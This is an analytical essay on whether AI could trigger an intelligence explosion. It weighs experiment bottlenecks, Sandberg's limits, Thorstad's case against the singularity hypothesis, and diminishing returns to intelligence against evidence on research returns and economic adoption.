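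The savings could come partly from better predictions, because a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from simply guessing that the next score would equal the last and the lowest error that random variation allows. Because that lowest error isn't zero, researchers would have to run some experiments even with the best possible predictions.

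Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their results to Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-sustaining acceleration. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, choosing experiments better would make progress self-sustaining over most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The calculation assumes that results from one chip carry over to the largest laboratories, a point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree.

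### Sandberg's seven limits

Compute is only one of the factors that might limit AI. In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg listed seven limiting factors on a mailing list and asked which mattered most. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote their essay on the intelligence explosion in reply.

| Sandberg's limit | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| Economic growth | Human-level AI would drive the economy, so earlier growth rates would stop mattering |
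| Investment | Governments and companies would compete to fund it |
| Gathering information by experiment | Cleverer researchers find faster experiments |
| Software complexity | An AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Hardware | A shortage would slow only the early stages |
| Bandwidth | Most research divides into parts that separate systems can do without waiting for one another |
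| The speed of light | Signals in the brain are so slow that electronics could be a thousand times faster before this mattered |

The reply about investment has held up well. In 2011 the two men complained that hardly anyone was funding research on general AI, but they expected a boom like the internet's in the late 1990s. On hardware, they thought the first human-level AI would either need a supercomputer, which would make it hard to copy, or run on modest machines. They missed the important possibility that training would need far more compute than running a copy. Today's leading models are trained in enormous data centres, but each running copy needs only a small fraction of that compute, which is why Chan and colleagues could estimate that OpenAI's hardware might support 20 million AI researchers.

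Slow experiments are the most serious item on the list because experiments are the main source of new knowledge about the world. If they can't speed up, K grows slowly however fast I and C grow. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that laboratories are short of scientists. Their argument relies on the claim that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had reached the maximum speed of experiments at the same time.

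But this is a coincidence only if one thing limits research at a time. If research output is the harmonic mean of thinking and experiments, both can limit it at once. When both start at 1, doubling either one raises output to 1.33. A laboratory in that position would be right to want more scientists, but a million times as many wouldn't quite double its output. Its shortage of scientists is evidence that the first few extra researchers would help, but almost no evidence about how much the millionth would add.

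Loosemore and Goertzel are more convincing when they say that good researchers find quicker ways to get the same information. Opus 5.5 did so when it matched the experts with less computing time. But some questions are about a length of time, such as whether a drug is safe to take for ten years, and nobody can observe that directly without waiting ten years. A brilliant researcher might find a chemical sign of harm that appears within a month, but would need long-term studies, old or new, to know that the sign was reliable.

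This limit affects AI research less than most sciences. Its experiments are mostly training runs, which need chips and electricity rather than patients or growing seasons, so faster chips speed them up. AI could therefore improve rapidly at designing AI while medicine and materials science progressed much more slowly. An intelligence explosion would look much smaller if measured by new drugs than by the efficiency of software.

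### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that limits like these together make an intelligence explosion very unlikely. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The claim requires extremely fast growth that continues for a long time. A period of fast growth isn't enough, as the failed forecast of an infinite population showed. Thorstad thinks a claim this strong needs equally strong evidence, which he doesn't find.

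He has several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 new drugs approved in the US, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Technology also gets closer to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.

Bottlenecks are another reason. As with slow experiments, if a tenth of the work can't speed up, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. This is the harmonic mean again, with a weight of 10% on the fixed part. Thorstad also mentions, as a reason for pessimism, an economic model in which the components of growth multiply, so one bad component reduces the contribution of all the good ones.

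His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in compute produced roughly linear gains.

The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more able than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example compares skill at design rather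 than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did.

In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. An earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2022), traces this to a misreading of Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor counts about every two years. Bostrom assumed that roughly constant effort had sustained the doublings, which would mean that chips got easier to improve as they got better. In fact, the effort needed to maintain the pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which is a decisive objection to that particular model.

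The strongest response to Thorstad also comes from these figures. Over those 43 years, research effort rose eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. Transistor counts doubled every two years, or more than 21 times in total. Each doubling of research effort therefore produced about five doublings in chip capacity, in line with the returns that supported the chip technology loop. With returns that high, progress would speed up if the number of AI researchers grew with chip capacity, even as ideas got much harder to find.

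Diminishing returns don't rule out an intelligence explosion by themselves, because one can still happen if returns diminish slowly enough. They diminish too fast in Yudkowsky's example, where gains shrink by 10% each round, and in a similar example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where a system improves forever but never more than doubles its intelligence. There is less evidence on how fast returns diminish for software than for chips. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns could plausibly be high enough for runaway growth but calls the picture mixed.

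The comparison between compute and performance is also weaker than it looks, because some measures, such as Elo ratings, are already logarithmic. A chess program that gains 400 Elo points a decade improves linearly by its rating, but its odds of winning against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. The weather example is much better evidence for Thorstad, because the limit there comes from the atmosphere, not the choice of scale.

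Thorstad's bottleneck argument still holds, but it allows faster growth than he suggests. Ord considers a tenfold speedup in AI research potentially dangerous, though it would fall far short of infinite growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophers' criticisms, similarly rejects the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but treats rapid self-improvement as a credible safety concern. I think this is about right. Thorstad succeeds against people who are confident that AI will become thousands of times more intelligent within months. He doesn't show that AI is unlikely to make a decade of ordinary progress in one year, which would be enough to overwhelm most governments.

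### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Research could also slow down because better thinking stops helping. In July 2026, Noah Smith discussed this in Noahpinion as one of two explanations for the economy's slow response to AI. The other is bottlenecks, which the writer Ruxandra Teslo blames.

Chollet defines intelligence as a ratio of skill to information and argues that this ratio has a maximum. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He accepts that machines have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but says that people can get most of these from tools. The writer Clifford Sosin adds that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts without producing new ones. Reasoning works extremely well in mathematics and programming, where the gaps are regular and people can check the answers, and less well in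 complex systems that people can understand only by observing them.

The AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, even an enormous rise in I could have little effect on this kind of output.

The forecasting tournament described in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* is partial evidence against this. The best amateurs were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away, so most people were evidently far from the limit of what anyone could predict. But Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained forecasters, and the tournament can't show how much more accurate the best of those could become. It would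 be easy to test this directly by having AI systems and teams of top forecasters answer the same questions over several years.

Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if it never reasons much better than the best people. One of Smith's three reasons is about growth in compute. Companies can build more data centres and run more copies of an AI, while the supply of human minds depends on birth rates. The other two reasons are about knowledge.

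One is the knowledge that workers have but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss knows the whole process, because it consists of countless small techniques spread across many employees. AI could help other manufacturers catch up by analysing recordings of their own workers and machines, suggesting small changes and learning from the results. This would take a lot of data and experimentation but no superhuman insight.

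Smith also describes "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to understand or explain. For example, language models can produce fluent speech even though linguists never found a simple set of rules for it. Smith suggests that economics or the behaviour of plasma might be similar. This is speculative, since some of these systems may be chaotic, in which case no amount of data would allow long-range prediction.

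### Bottlenecks outside the machine

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but think its effects on society will come only as fast as people and institutions change. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 Knight Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which also had enormous effects without acting as an independent species.

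Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI research is close to being fully automated. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This fits the results of Jaffe and Sherburn, whose models excelled when they had a clear score to improve. The test used agents from 2026, though, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it as models improve.

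The economy's slow response so far is consistent with both bottlenecks and diminishing returns, but the two explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose finding a new drug takes four years and testing it in people takes six. If testing is the bottleneck, an AI that finds the drug in a month cuts the total from ten years to about six, and an even better AI saves at most another month. Halving the trials would save three more years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that clinical trials limit what AI can do in medicine, but see this as a reason to ask whether computer simulations and different regulations could make testing faster.

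If intelligence has diminishing returns, faster trials would help too, because companies could test more drugs. But much smarter AI wouldn't choose much better candidates. The share of drugs that succeed in trials would rise at first and then level off, even as models kept improving at mathematics. If it kept climbing with each new generation of models, diminishing returns would be a poor explanation for the slow economy, and the case for reforming trials would be stronger.

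The explanations also differ on where change should come first. Bottlenecks should delay it most where regulators, customers or old working habits obstruct it, and least in a new company that can organise itself around AI from the start. Diminishing returns should appear even in that company, once it has all the AI copies it can use and a smarter model no longer improves its decisions. Comparing new and old companies that use the same models would be more informative than national productivity figures, which combine the two.
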